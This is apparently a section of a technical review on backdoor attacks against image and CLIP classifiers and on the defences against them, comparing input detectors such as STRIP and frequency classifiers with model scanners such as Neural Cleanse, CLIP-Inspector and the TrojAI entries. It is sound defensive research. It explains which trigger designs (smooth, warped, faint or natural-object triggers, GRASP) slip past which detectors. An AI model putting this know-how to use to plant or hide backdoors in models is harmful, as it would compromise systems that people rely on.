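Using the retrained classifier to clean the training set as well made almost no difference, and the attack success rate fell only to 13.03%. A likely reason is that the classifier missed 14.47% of the poisoned images, which can be enough to teach a model the backdoor.

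### Whether retraining settles the matter

On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues first tuned the classifier on a trigger smoothed by simple filtering. It then recognised that trigger with 95.67% accuracy but failed to detect other filtered triggers or the optimised one. When they tuned it on the optimised trigger instead, it detected an average of 89.37% of images with filtered triggers absent from its training data. Its accuracy on the optimised trigger was 82.49%, and the attack success rate fell from 97.25% to 19.72%.

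They explain this by measuring how far triggered images lie from typical clean images in the classifier's last layer. Of all the smooth triggers they tried, the optimised one produced the images closest to the clean ones. If the classifier moves its boundary close enough to the clean images to detect this trigger, it also detects triggers that lie farther out in the same direction, but it could still miss a trigger in a different direction.

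A closer boundary can also flag more clean images as triggered, and on CIFAR-10 it probably did. Since 19.72% of the triggered images both passed the classifier and fooled the model, the detection rate was at most 80.28%. With an accuracy of 82.49%, and again assuming that half of the test images were clean, the false alarm rate was at most 15.3%. The true rate is probably near that limit, because nearly every triggered image that passes the classifier fools the model. The original classifier's false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 2.3%.

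Zeng and colleagues did not test a new trigger optimised against the retrained classifier, which would be an attacker's natural next step. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) argues that anyone designing a detector should assume the attacker knows the defence and can adapt to it, because the defender can't adapt to future attacks. By that standard, retraining the classifier does not end the threat from optimised triggers.

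Inspection still helps the defender, because it leaves the attacker fewer triggers to choose from, and some of those work badly. The triggers made by simple filtering had an average attack success rate of only 75.54%, and they reduced the model's accuracy on clean images from 85.50% to 76.29%, which a buyer might well notice. The optimised trigger had neither drawback, so a defender can't count on a smooth trigger having them.

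### Faint triggers

A detector that looks for unusual pixels or frequencies relies on the trigger standing out from the normal variation between photographs. Halving a pattern's strength halves its visibility d, according to the visibility formula. A trigger can also be hard to detect if it changes only a few frequencies. A frequency classifier largely missed one such trigger, the 2025 trigger in *3S-Attack*.

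A pattern that is faint in the image can still have a strong effect on the model, and a detector that measures this effect can find it. When Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on a nearly transparent trigger, it missed only 0.10% of the triggered images at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. They also found that making the trigger harder for STRIP to detect makes the attack somewhat less successful.

Using the model's responses doesn't always reveal a trigger. FREAK had a detection rate of 49.05% and a false alarm rate of 13.86% on the faint high-frequency trigger in *Checkerboard*. The paper explains that such a weak pattern does not cause the strong frequency anomaly that FREAK measures. STRIP and FREAK measure different responses from the model, and a trigger may cause one without the other.

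### Warped images

A warp moves existing pixels, which violates the assumption that a trigger adds something to the image. At each point, brightness changes by roughly its local slope multiplied by the distance the pixels move. A half-pixel shift changes the values by only 1 grey level in a sky whose brightness varies by 2 levels per pixel, but it can change them by 50 at an edge where the brightness jumps by 100. The large changes therefore occur along edges, where clean photographs also vary most.

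Shifting by half a pixel usually averages neighbouring pixels, which slightly smooths the picture. A classifier trained to recognise added roughness would look for the opposite effect, which may explain why frequency classifiers miss most warped images. FREAK misses them too, even though it uses the model. Detectors that make no assumption about added content, such as TeCo and IBD-PSC, do better.

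### Triggers that vary from image to image

Averaging a class of images, searching for repeated blocks and reconstructing a fixed pattern all assume that the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, so they can miss one that varies. Suppose 10% of the 5,000 images in the earlier example are poisoned, and at a certain pixel the trigger adds 60 grey levels to half of the poisoned images and subtracts 60 from the other half. These changes cancel out, so the class average stays the same, but the variance rises from 60² = 3,600 to 3,600 + 0.10 × 60² = 3,960. For normally distributed brightness, this rise is about 5 standard errors, so a defender who also checks the variance can still notice it. With changes of 16 levels, the rise would be only about 0.4 standard errors.

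Varying the trigger from image to image does not by itself protect it from a detector that examines each image separately, because such a detector does not look for a pattern repeated across images. For example, the frequency classifier in the *3S-Attack* retest caught nearly all the images with ISSBA's varying pattern.

### Ordinary objects

The hardest triggers to find are real objects in unedited photographs. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They trained face-recognition models on the photographs, with a poisoning rate of 25%.

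Six of the objects made the standard VGG16 network classify photographs as the target person at least 98% of the time. The earrings worked only 69% of the time. The researchers found that the model relies mostly on the middle of the face, so triggers at the edge have less effect. Moving the sunglasses off the face with image-editing software reduced their success rate from 99% to 81%. Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the photographs did little to stop the larger triggers, such as the sunglasses and the bandana.

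In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large public photograph collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects such as jeans, chairs and chain-link fences that often appear beside other things. They then relabelled some of those photographs without changing any pixels. In Open Images, the resulting backdoors worked 68% of the time on average, and accuracy on clean images fell from 79% to 72%.

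Both groups tested three detectors that consult the model. The table gives the average share of triggered or poisoned images that each one caught.

| Trigger | STRIP | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 34% | 44% | 43% |
| Sunglasses | 41% | 41% | 47% |
| Tattoo, outline | 11% | 43% | 54% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 21% | 44% | 48% |
| White tape | 39% | 41% | 41% |
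| Bandana | 39% | 45% | 42% |
| Objects already in public photographs | 4.0% | 65.0% | 9.7% |

In the face study, STRIP's threshold allowed 5% false alarms, while activation clustering wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean images and so did no better than guessing. Removing the images that spectral signatures flagged and then retraining reduced the attack success rate by less than 2% for the faces and by 4% for the public photographs.

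Wenger and colleagues explain that STRIP works best on triggers with bright, distinctive patterns, which remain visible when STRIP overlays another image. Sunglasses and tattoos fade into the overlaid image, so the model's prediction varies as much as it would for a clean image. They also found that photographs with and without a physical trigger activate many of the same neurons, probably because the model already has features for such objects. This undermines activation clustering, which assumes that triggered images activate different neurons from clean ones.

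The high poisoning rate may explain part of the failure. With ten people and a quarter of the training set poisoned, about 77% of the photographs labelled as the target person are poisoned, so the genuine ones are the outliers, as in the traffic-sign attack. Spectral signatures and activation clustering might do better against an attacker who poisoned fewer images. STRIP examines images one at a time while the model is in use, so the makeup of the class doesn't affect it in this way. Its low detection rates are therefore stronger evidence that natural objects are hard to detect as triggers.

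### The argument for a limit

These results suggest a general argument:

1. A detector that sees only pixels can flag only departures from ordinary images.
2. Some images with triggers are ordinary images.
3. Therefore, such a detector cannot catch them.

The first premise needs a qualification. A detector can perfectly well flag every photograph with sunglasses, but it will then also flag people who are simply wearing sunglasses. Let q be the share of clean photographs that contain the object, and suppose that these look just like the photographs with the trigger. A detector that flags a share D of the triggered photographs must then flag the same share of the clean ones that contain the object. These alone contribute q · D to the false alarm rate F, so

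D ≤ F/q

If the trigger is an ordinary pair of sunglasses and 2% of clean photographs show sunglasses, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.5% can catch at most 25% of triggered photographs. If only one clean photograph in 10,000 contains the trigger object, the detector can flag every photograph that contains it and stay well below that false alarm rate. But a defender who doesn't know which object is the trigger would have to flag every photograph containing any rare object. If there were 1,000 such objects, each appearing independently in 0.1% of clean photographs, about 63% of clean photographs would contain at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

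The second premise, that triggered images are indistinguishable from clean ones, is clearly true of the relabelled public photographs, because the attack uses ordinary photographs. It isn't true of the smooth trigger on the traffic signs. Retraining raised the detection rate for those images to 85.53% with only 13% false alarms, which would have been impossible if they were indistinguishable from clean ones. The original classifier missed them because it had learned the wrong differences. Better training can correct this kind of failure, but it can't help a pixel detector tell an attacker's sunglasses from anyone else's.

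Edited images that merely look plausible fall between these two cases. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. A careful pixel detector might find the pasted edges, but Khaddaj and colleagues point out that better editing could remove such clues.

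### Adding the label

The argument applies only to detectors that use pixels alone. The relabelled photographs are ordinary images with the wrong labels. A person who checked the labels would notice a guitar labelled as an umbrella, and a classifier trained on trusted data might flag it too. In the face study, most of the photographs filed under the target person's name were poisoned, so even a quick look should have revealed other people's faces.

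Checking for incorrect labels doesn't catch the cats with hats, because their labels are correct. The check also can't be used once the model is running, because new images, such as a camera image of a stranger in sunglasses, have no labels.

### Adding the model

A detector that uses the model can test whether an object determines the prediction. Sunglasses are ordinary objects, but a model should not identify everyone who wears a particular pair as the same person. SentiNet pastes the suspicious region onto other images, which could in principle reveal this behavior, although STRIP's results show that a poorly suited test can miss it. Using the model can also help detect triggers with inconspicuous frequencies. In *3S-Attack*, activation clustering identified the trigger's target class where a frequency classifier had failed.

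A model's behaviour doesn't show whether an attacker caused it. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", although nobody had altered the training data. They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures made a model more likely to predict "deer". A detector that flags such images has found a real weakness in the model, but not an attack. This is a false alarm only if the defender is looking for attackers rather than unreliable predictions.

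Khaddaj and colleagues therefore propose an explicit assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature as anything an image either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with the feature, measured as how strongly it favours their labels, when exactly k training images have that feature. The images it is tested on are not among those used for training. The strength of the feature is

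s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature is strong if one more training image containing it makes the model noticeably better at recognising it, as with a rare dog breed but not with sky. To measure the strength of a trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled them, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical detector uses an approximation that needs less computation, and flags the training images that contain the strongest feature.

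One argument for assuming that the attacker's trigger is the strongest feature is that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to look for the attacker's first. This is convincing if the aim is to find the model's worst weakness, but less so if the aim is to find tampering. An attacker may be satisfied with the second-best trigger, and the detector would then remove useful clean images instead of the poisoned ones.

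### What theory rules out

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* concludes that, under very general assumptions, no detector can work against every attack without some knowledge of the attack or the data. Much published work doesn't state what it assumes about either, so according to the paper, many proposed detectors are likely to fail on attacks their inventors didn't test. Retests of STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo gave different results in different papers, which is consistent with this prediction.

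Limiting the attacker can make detection possible again. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), an attacker changes how a function behaves on one input, the trigger, and keeps its behaviour the same almost everywhere else. The defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't pick one that is easy to hide.

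With unlimited computation, the VC dimension of the class of functions essentially determines whether the defender can win. This is the largest number of inputs to which the functions can assign every possible combination of two labels. It also determines whether the class can be learned from examples. With limited computation, any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. For decision trees of moderate size, defence is easier than learning.

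If a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation exists, efficient defence against backdoors is impossible for general circuits of moderate size. The technique scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Neural networks can compute whatever such circuits compute, so a sufficiently skilled attacker who controls the weights might hide a trigger this way. This worst-case result doesn't show that a backdoor learned from poisoned photographs in ordinary training is equally well hidden.

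## Scanning the model, and how it compares with inspecting inputs

An ordinary pair of sunglasses leaves no unusual pixels for a detector to find, but a model that has learned them as a trigger differs from one that hasn't. Model scanning looks for this difference before the model is deployed. One approach, trigger inversion, searches for an input change that makes the model assign many images to the same class. Another, weight analysis, examines the model's parameters without running any images through it.

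### Neural Cleanse: one search per class

Neural Cleanse, the scanner by Wang and colleagues, searches for the smallest change that makes the model classify every image as a given class. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the scanner repeats the search for each class and checks whether one change is unusually small. Making a clean model classify every photograph as a stop sign takes a large change, perhaps pasting in most of a stop sign. If the model has a backdoor for that class, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works can't be larger than the trigger.

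For a candidate class t, the search adjusts a mask m and a pattern p, as in the patch formula, to minimise the average over clean images x of

ℓ(t, f((1 − m) · x + m · p)) + λ · ‖m‖₁

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model f gives class t a high probability for the altered image. The second is the sum of the mask values, multiplied by a constant λ. Without this term, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of class t. If λ is too large, the mask becomes too small to change the model's prediction. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images still ended up in class t. Cognitive Distillation also penalises mask size, but it finds a separate mask for each image instead of one that works on all of them.

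Suppose a model has ten classes, and the searches end with masks of 52, 48, 55, 60, 47, 51, 58, 49, 53 and 12 pixels. The scanner then calculates an anomaly index:

1. The median of the ten sizes is 51.5.
2. The distances from this median range from 0.5 to 39.5, and their own median is 3.5. This is the median absolute deviation.
3. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 5.19. For normally distributed data, this factor turns the median absolute deviation into an estimate of the standard deviation.
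4. The last mask is 39.5 pixels below the median, so its index is 39.5/5.19 = 7.6.

The threshold is 2, so the scanner flags the last class as the target of a backdoor. The 60-pixel mask has an index of 1.6, and the scanner wouldn't flag it even if the index were above 2, because only unusually small masks suggest a backdoor.

The median is useful here because the outlier hardly affects it. The ordinary standard deviation of these ten sizes is 12.8, mostly because of the 12-pixel mask, so that mask is only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. Among ten values, none can be more than 3 standard deviations from the mean.

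Wang and colleagues chose the threshold of 2 because a value that far out is more than 95% likely to be an outlier. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) wrongly concludes from this that any model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. If mask sizes in a clean model were normally distributed, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. About 21% of clean models with ten classes, and 63% of those with 43, would have at least one such class. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are.

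### What the searches found

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean one an index below 2, so the scanner classified all of them correctly. It was less accurate at identifying which classes were targeted. In a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 people, it flagged the target and 23 other people. Chance alone would produce about 29 such errors if the sizes were normally distributed, but the clean version of the model had none, so chance may not explain them.

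For the white square on traffic signs, the search recovered a mask of 14.7 pixels in the correct corner, close to the real size of 16. Two face-recognition models came from an attack that designs its trigger around particular neurons, and their recovered masks were about a tenth and a sixth of the size of the real triggers and in other parts of the image. All the recovered triggers worked more than 97.5% of the time. A defender who recovers a trigger can therefore activate the backdoor, but may not know what the attacker's trigger looks like.

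The search took 14.6 seconds per class for the model with 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours for all of them. For a model with 2,622 people, it could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of the classes mostly settled after about ten steps, so they stopped most searches there and completed only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones. This cut the time from 5.2 to 1.3 hours and still found the target.

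Later work found more serious errors. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse can find a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody has poisoned. One trigger it recovered on CIFAR-10 looked like an airplane, so a model could reasonably classify images containing it as airplanes without having a backdoor for that class. The search can also get stuck in a poor solution and miss even the patch triggers it was designed to find.

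Scanning is also harder when a trigger works only on certain source classes, because no small change then sends all images to the target. The defender can instead search every pair of source and target classes, but 43 classes require 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches. K-Arm, a scanner developed in the TrojAI programme, makes this more practical by repeatedly choosing which search to continue, based on how small the trigger is and how quickly it is shrinking. Reese and colleagues report that this cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two scanners that search every class in full.

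### CLIP-Inspector: fixing the size and comparing the success

A faint pattern over the whole image violates the assumption that a trigger fits within a small mask. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for such triggers in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class. Many companies pay a provider to adapt CLIP by prompt tuning. The provider trains a small extra network that adjusts the texts to suit each image, and leaves the two large encoders unchanged. A dishonest provider can put a backdoor in the extra network, where a scanner that examines only the encoders won't find it.

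Neural Cleanse requires a success rate of about 99% and compares the sizes of the masks. CLIP-Inspector instead limits the size of the change and compares how well it works. For each class c, it searches for one pattern δ that changes no pixel value by more than 4 levels out of 255 and maximises the average of

s_c(x + δ) − max s_k(x + δ), over all other classes k

where s_c is the model's score for class c. If an altered image scores 0.20 for class c and 0.26 for its strongest rival, the margin is −0.06, and the pattern has to make it positive for class c to win. The scanner uses 1,000 unlabelled images that needn't resemble those the model will see in use.

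The scanner then measures how often each pattern works on other images and the loss during the search. It expresses both numbers in standard deviations from the average over all classes, subtracts the loss figure from the success figure and standardises the result again. If any class scores 2 or more, the scanner flags the model.

Jindal and colleagues trained one clean model and four backdoored ones on each of ten datasets. They compared CLIP-Inspector with adapted versions of Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor, which looks for triggers that change few pixels.

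| Scanner | AUC for models | Target classes found (of 40) | Other classes flagged (of 2,180) | Time for 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | 0.973 | 37 | 3 | Under 1 hour |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.495 | 4 | 140 | 6 hours |
| Pixel Backdoor | 0.687 | 24 | 55 | 8 hours |

CLIP-Inspector judged 47 of the 50 models correctly, missing two of the 40 backdoored models and flagging one of the ten clean ones. Its accuracy was 94%, but calling every model backdoored would have scored 80%. With only ten clean models, the true false alarm rate could be below 1% or above 40%.

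The scanner found the target class in eight of the ten models with the WaNet warp, even though its pattern only adds to pixel values and doesn't move pixels. Frequency classifiers mostly miss warped images, so scanning has a clear advantage here. The older scanners did badly partly because most of the triggers in the test were ones they weren't designed to find.

Each scan covered at most 50 candidate classes, and the target was always among them. A defender with 1,000 classes would have to scan them all, which could take up to 20 hours at the same speed. CLIP-Inspector also did worse where the model distinguished classes poorly, as with aircraft types and satellite images. Jindal and colleagues did not test it on natural objects as triggers.

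They did test an attacker who trains the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger, so that the search has less information to guide it. The scanner still detected the backdoors reliably, and the attack success rate fell by 30% to 40%. But Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, an attack enhancement that changes how the model's output varies near triggered images. It evaded gradient-based inversion without making the attack less effective.

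### Reading the weights

A simple form of weight analysis uses only the last layer, which has one row of weights for each class. In most networks, the features that enter this layer are never negative. Training has to give the target class the highest score for any image with the trigger, so it tends to put unusually large positive weights in that class's row. Reese and colleagues describe how a team at the University of California, San Diego, adds up each row and tests whether one sum is an outlier.

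They use Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. Suppose the sums for ten classes are 2.7, 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 and 5.9. The gap is 2.5 and the range is 3.2, so Q is 0.78, well above the usual cut-off of about 0.47 for ten values.

Other methods summarise each layer with statistics such as its average weight, extreme weights and singular values. A classifier then learns from many clean and backdoored models which combinations of these statistics suggest a backdoor. This resembles Zeng and colleagues' frequency classifier, except that each training example is a whole model rather than an image. Few defenders have hundreds of suitable models, and training them takes far more computation than adding noise to photographs.

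Weights are also hard to compare directly. Renumbering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does, so two networks trained from different random starting points may store similar features in different places. Sorting each layer's weights by size removes this difference. On small convolutional networks for handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC of a linear classifier from 0.54 to 0.87, and on vision transformers for German traffic signs, from 0.44 to 0.90. But sorting discards the original positions, which are useful when all the models come from the same pretrained network. In one such test, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

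### How the TrojAI rounds worked

The American intelligence agencies' TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, compared these approaches on a much larger scale. Its testers, led by the standards institute NIST, built 19,264 models for image recognition, text processing, malware detection and other tasks, and put backdoors in about half of them.

According to Reese and colleagues, in each round NIST published a set of training models and kept the test models on its own servers. Teams submitted their scanners as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on those servers without internet access. The teams got back only results and logs. They could resubmit roughly every twelve hours, so a team might have tuned its scanner to the test set by trial and error, and NIST kept a third set of models to check for this.

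The first image rounds used artificial traffic signs in front of street photographs, with coloured polygons as triggers. Later rounds added colour filters over the whole image and triggers that worked only on one class, in one place or in one colour. For the triggers limited to one class, the testers also put the polygon on images of other classes and left their labels correct, so that the model had to learn the combination of polygon and class.

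At first, NIST ranked the teams by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 99% probability of having a backdoor results in a loss of 4.6, while 60% results in 0.9. Teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities, so NIST switched to the AUC. The AUC is a better measure of how well a team ranked the models, but it doesn't show whether the team could have chosen a good threshold for an unfamiliar kind of model.

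### Why inversion outlasted weight analysis

In the four image classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best AUCs for trigger inversion were between 0.91 and 0.93. Reese and colleagues give results for both approaches in three later image rounds.

| Round | Task | Trigger inversion | Linear weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
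| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.52 |

Weight analysis won clearly in September 2022 but performed close to chance five months later. A different method based on weight statistics scored 0.75 in the February round, still well below inversion.

Reese and colleagues consider inversion arguably the most successful approach of the programme, especially as models grew. A large model has many parameters it hardly needs, so training can spread a backdoor over them in changes too small to stand out from normal variation. The weight classifier also has more features to consider in a larger model, so it needs more example models. But NIST published fewer of these over time, from 1,000 in the first round to about a dozen in some of the last rounds. Inversion depends less on example models because it tests the behaviour of the model under inspection.

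The table can't isolate the effect of model size. Judging by total file sizes, the models in the February round were about twice as large on average as those in the other two, but they also came from more varied datasets. Fine-tuning probably contributed to the high score in September. If the models share a pretrained starting point, the defender can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes, which makes a backdoor much easier to find. A company that downloads a fine-tuned version of a public model may be able to do this, but one that receives a model trained from scratch can't.

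Inversion can also recover a trigger that others can check by applying it to new images and seeing whether the predictions change, whereas a weight classifier gives only a probability.

### Triggers nobody planted

Both kinds of scanner raised many false alarms during the programme, often because the testers' clean models had ordinary weaknesses. A model may learn, for instance, to associate cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and warn that attackers might exploit them as they would planted trojans. Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball is a similar case. NIST tried to limit the problem by training accurate models that resisted adversarial examples, but the problem persisted.

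Ex-Ray, one of the programme's methods, checks whether a recovered trigger merely reproduces the normal difference between two classes. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes the model classify deer as horses. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of internal features that, when swapped between deer and horse images, makes the model classify each animal as the other. It then finds the features responsible for the pattern's effect. If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern probably just adds something horse-like, and Ex-Ray rejects it as a backdoor trigger. Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

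The filter depends on the attacker choosing a trigger unlike the target class. It could miss a backdoor that used a natural feature of horses. Natural triggers are also worth finding, though, for a buyer who wants a reliable model.

### Poor transfer and incomplete removal

Methods that worked on one kind of data often failed on another. Inversion changes pixels in tiny steps, but text consists of separate words, so the teams had to rebuild their search methods. Methods were hard to transfer even between image tasks. An object detector predicts many boxes per image, each with its own class, and existing scanners took 50 hours on average to check one model, when the limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner designed for the task, took a few hundred seconds. Over two rounds, its accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for the adapted older scanners.

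After a scan finds a backdoor, someone still has to remove it. NIST rated removal methods by multiplying the share of attack success a method eliminated by the share of normal accuracy it preserved. If the attack success rate falls from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 95% to 85.5%, the score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. In the image classification round, simply pruning weights scored 0.52.

Another team checked the incoming images and left the model's weights unchanged. Its detector had learned from 288 other models how triggered images affect a model's internal activations. It compared the activations for each incoming image with those for 300 reference images. When the method refused suspicious images, it scored 0.79, with an attack success rate of 20%. Accuracy on clean models was 91% when the method refused images and 98% when it corrected the activations instead, which suggests that it refused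 about 7% of clean images. Correcting the activations also reduced the attack success rate to 7%.

A third team blurred the images or removed their high frequencies before classification. Like Zeng and colleagues' classifier, this method relies on triggers containing high frequencies, so it is likely to leave a smooth trigger intact.

Jindal and colleagues repaired the models by adding each trigger that CLIP-Inspector recovered to correctly labelled images and training the model a little further on them. This reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 6.1% with no loss of accuracy. They could measure the 6.1% because they knew the real triggers. A defender has only the recovered trigger to test with, so can't be sure that the attacker's trigger no longer works. Reese and colleagues therefore describe complete removal as unsolved.

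Scanning also has theoretical limits. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, at least in some kinds of model. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that mitigation may be practical without perfect detection, since a defender might weaken a backdoor without first confirming that it exists.

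### The two approaches side by side

| | Inspecting inputs | Scanning the model |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender needs | Usually clean images like those in use; many detectors also need the model's outputs or internals | Usually the model's weights, plus clean images for inversion or example models for weight analysis |
| When it runs | On the training set, or on every image in use | On delivery and after every update |
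| Cost | Milliseconds to seconds per image, for as long as the system runs | From seconds for simple weight analysis to days for inversion with many classes |
| What a positive result tells you | This image looks unusual, or the model reacts to it unusually | This model probably has a shortcut to some class; inversion also gives the class and a working trigger |
| Typical misses | Smooth patterns, warps and ordinary objects, depending on the detector | Triggers for certain source classes only, triggers outside the search's limits, and faint traces in large models |

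Neither kind of positive result shows that an attacker was involved.

### One million images a day

Suppose a system classifies one million images a day, of which 100 carry a trigger. Its operator uses a detector with a 98.5% detection rate and a 2.3% false alarm rate. Both figures come from Zeng and colleagues' frequency classifier. The detection rate is an average over three datasets, while the false alarm rate is for CIFAR-10 alone.

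The detector catches 98 or 99 of the triggered images. It also flags 2.3% of the other 999,900, or about 23,000 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 234 is right. If a person took ten seconds to check each alarm, the checks would take 64 hours a day. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. Such a low rate is hard to measure, because a test with 10,000 clean images would produce only one false alarm on average.

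The operator could instead refuse all flagged images without checking them. That may be acceptable for a website that can ask users for another photograph, but not for a self-driving car.

A model that changes once a month needs only twelve scans a year. CLIP-Inspector caught 95% of the backdoored models in its test and flagged 10% of the clean ones. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, scanning 1,000 models at these rates would give about 9 or 10 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Only about one alarm in 11 would be right, but most organisations have few models and can investigate each alarm with a second scanner or a new training run.

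A missed backdoor is more serious. If the scan misses it, all 100 triggered images get through every day until someone notices. The input detector lets through one or two a day on average for triggers it detects well, but an attacker who uses a smooth pattern or a warp may get most of the images past it. The operator can't rely on the next scan or the next image to correct either mistake, because the same blind spot usually remains.

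Scanning a model and inspecting its inputs also differ in computing time. STRIP's check took 6.1 milliseconds per traffic sign, so checking a million images a day would take 1.7 hours. At SentiNet's estimated 2.5 seconds per image, the same load would keep 29 machines running around the clock. A one-hour scan takes little time by comparison, even if the operator repeats it after every update.

### Using both

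The operator can scan each model before use and then inspect incoming images for triggers of any backdoor the scan missed. A fast frequency detector could check every image and pass the ones it flags to a slower detector that uses the model. If the second detector caught 90% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, about 89 correct alarms and 1,150 false ones would remain, so about one alarm in 14 would be correct. This assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes, which may not be true. The second detector would also miss about ten triggered images that the first had caught.

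A sudden rise in alarms for one predicted class could reveal an attack that no single alarm would prove. Suppose the model recognises 43 traffic signs, and the 23,000 false alarms are spread evenly over its predicted classes. Each class then has about 535 false alarms a day, with a chance variation of about 23. The triggered images could add as many as 98 alarms to one class, more than four times that variation. Real traffic signs aren't equally common, and one camera facing a fence could cause hundreds of false alarms, so the operator would need a record of normal days for comparison.

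Such a rise also tells the operator which class to scan, so a single search may be enough.

A scan can also make inspection easier. Once it has recovered a trigger, the operator can look for images that affect the model in the same way, rather than for anything unusual. Wang and colleagues propose a filter based on the neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger. In the traffic-sign model, these neurons had an average activation of 43 for clean images, 270 for images with the recovered trigger and 304 for images with the attacker's white square. The filter can therefore catch the original trigger even if the recovered one looks somewhat different. The operator could also run the filter over stored images to find out whether anyone has already used the backdoor.
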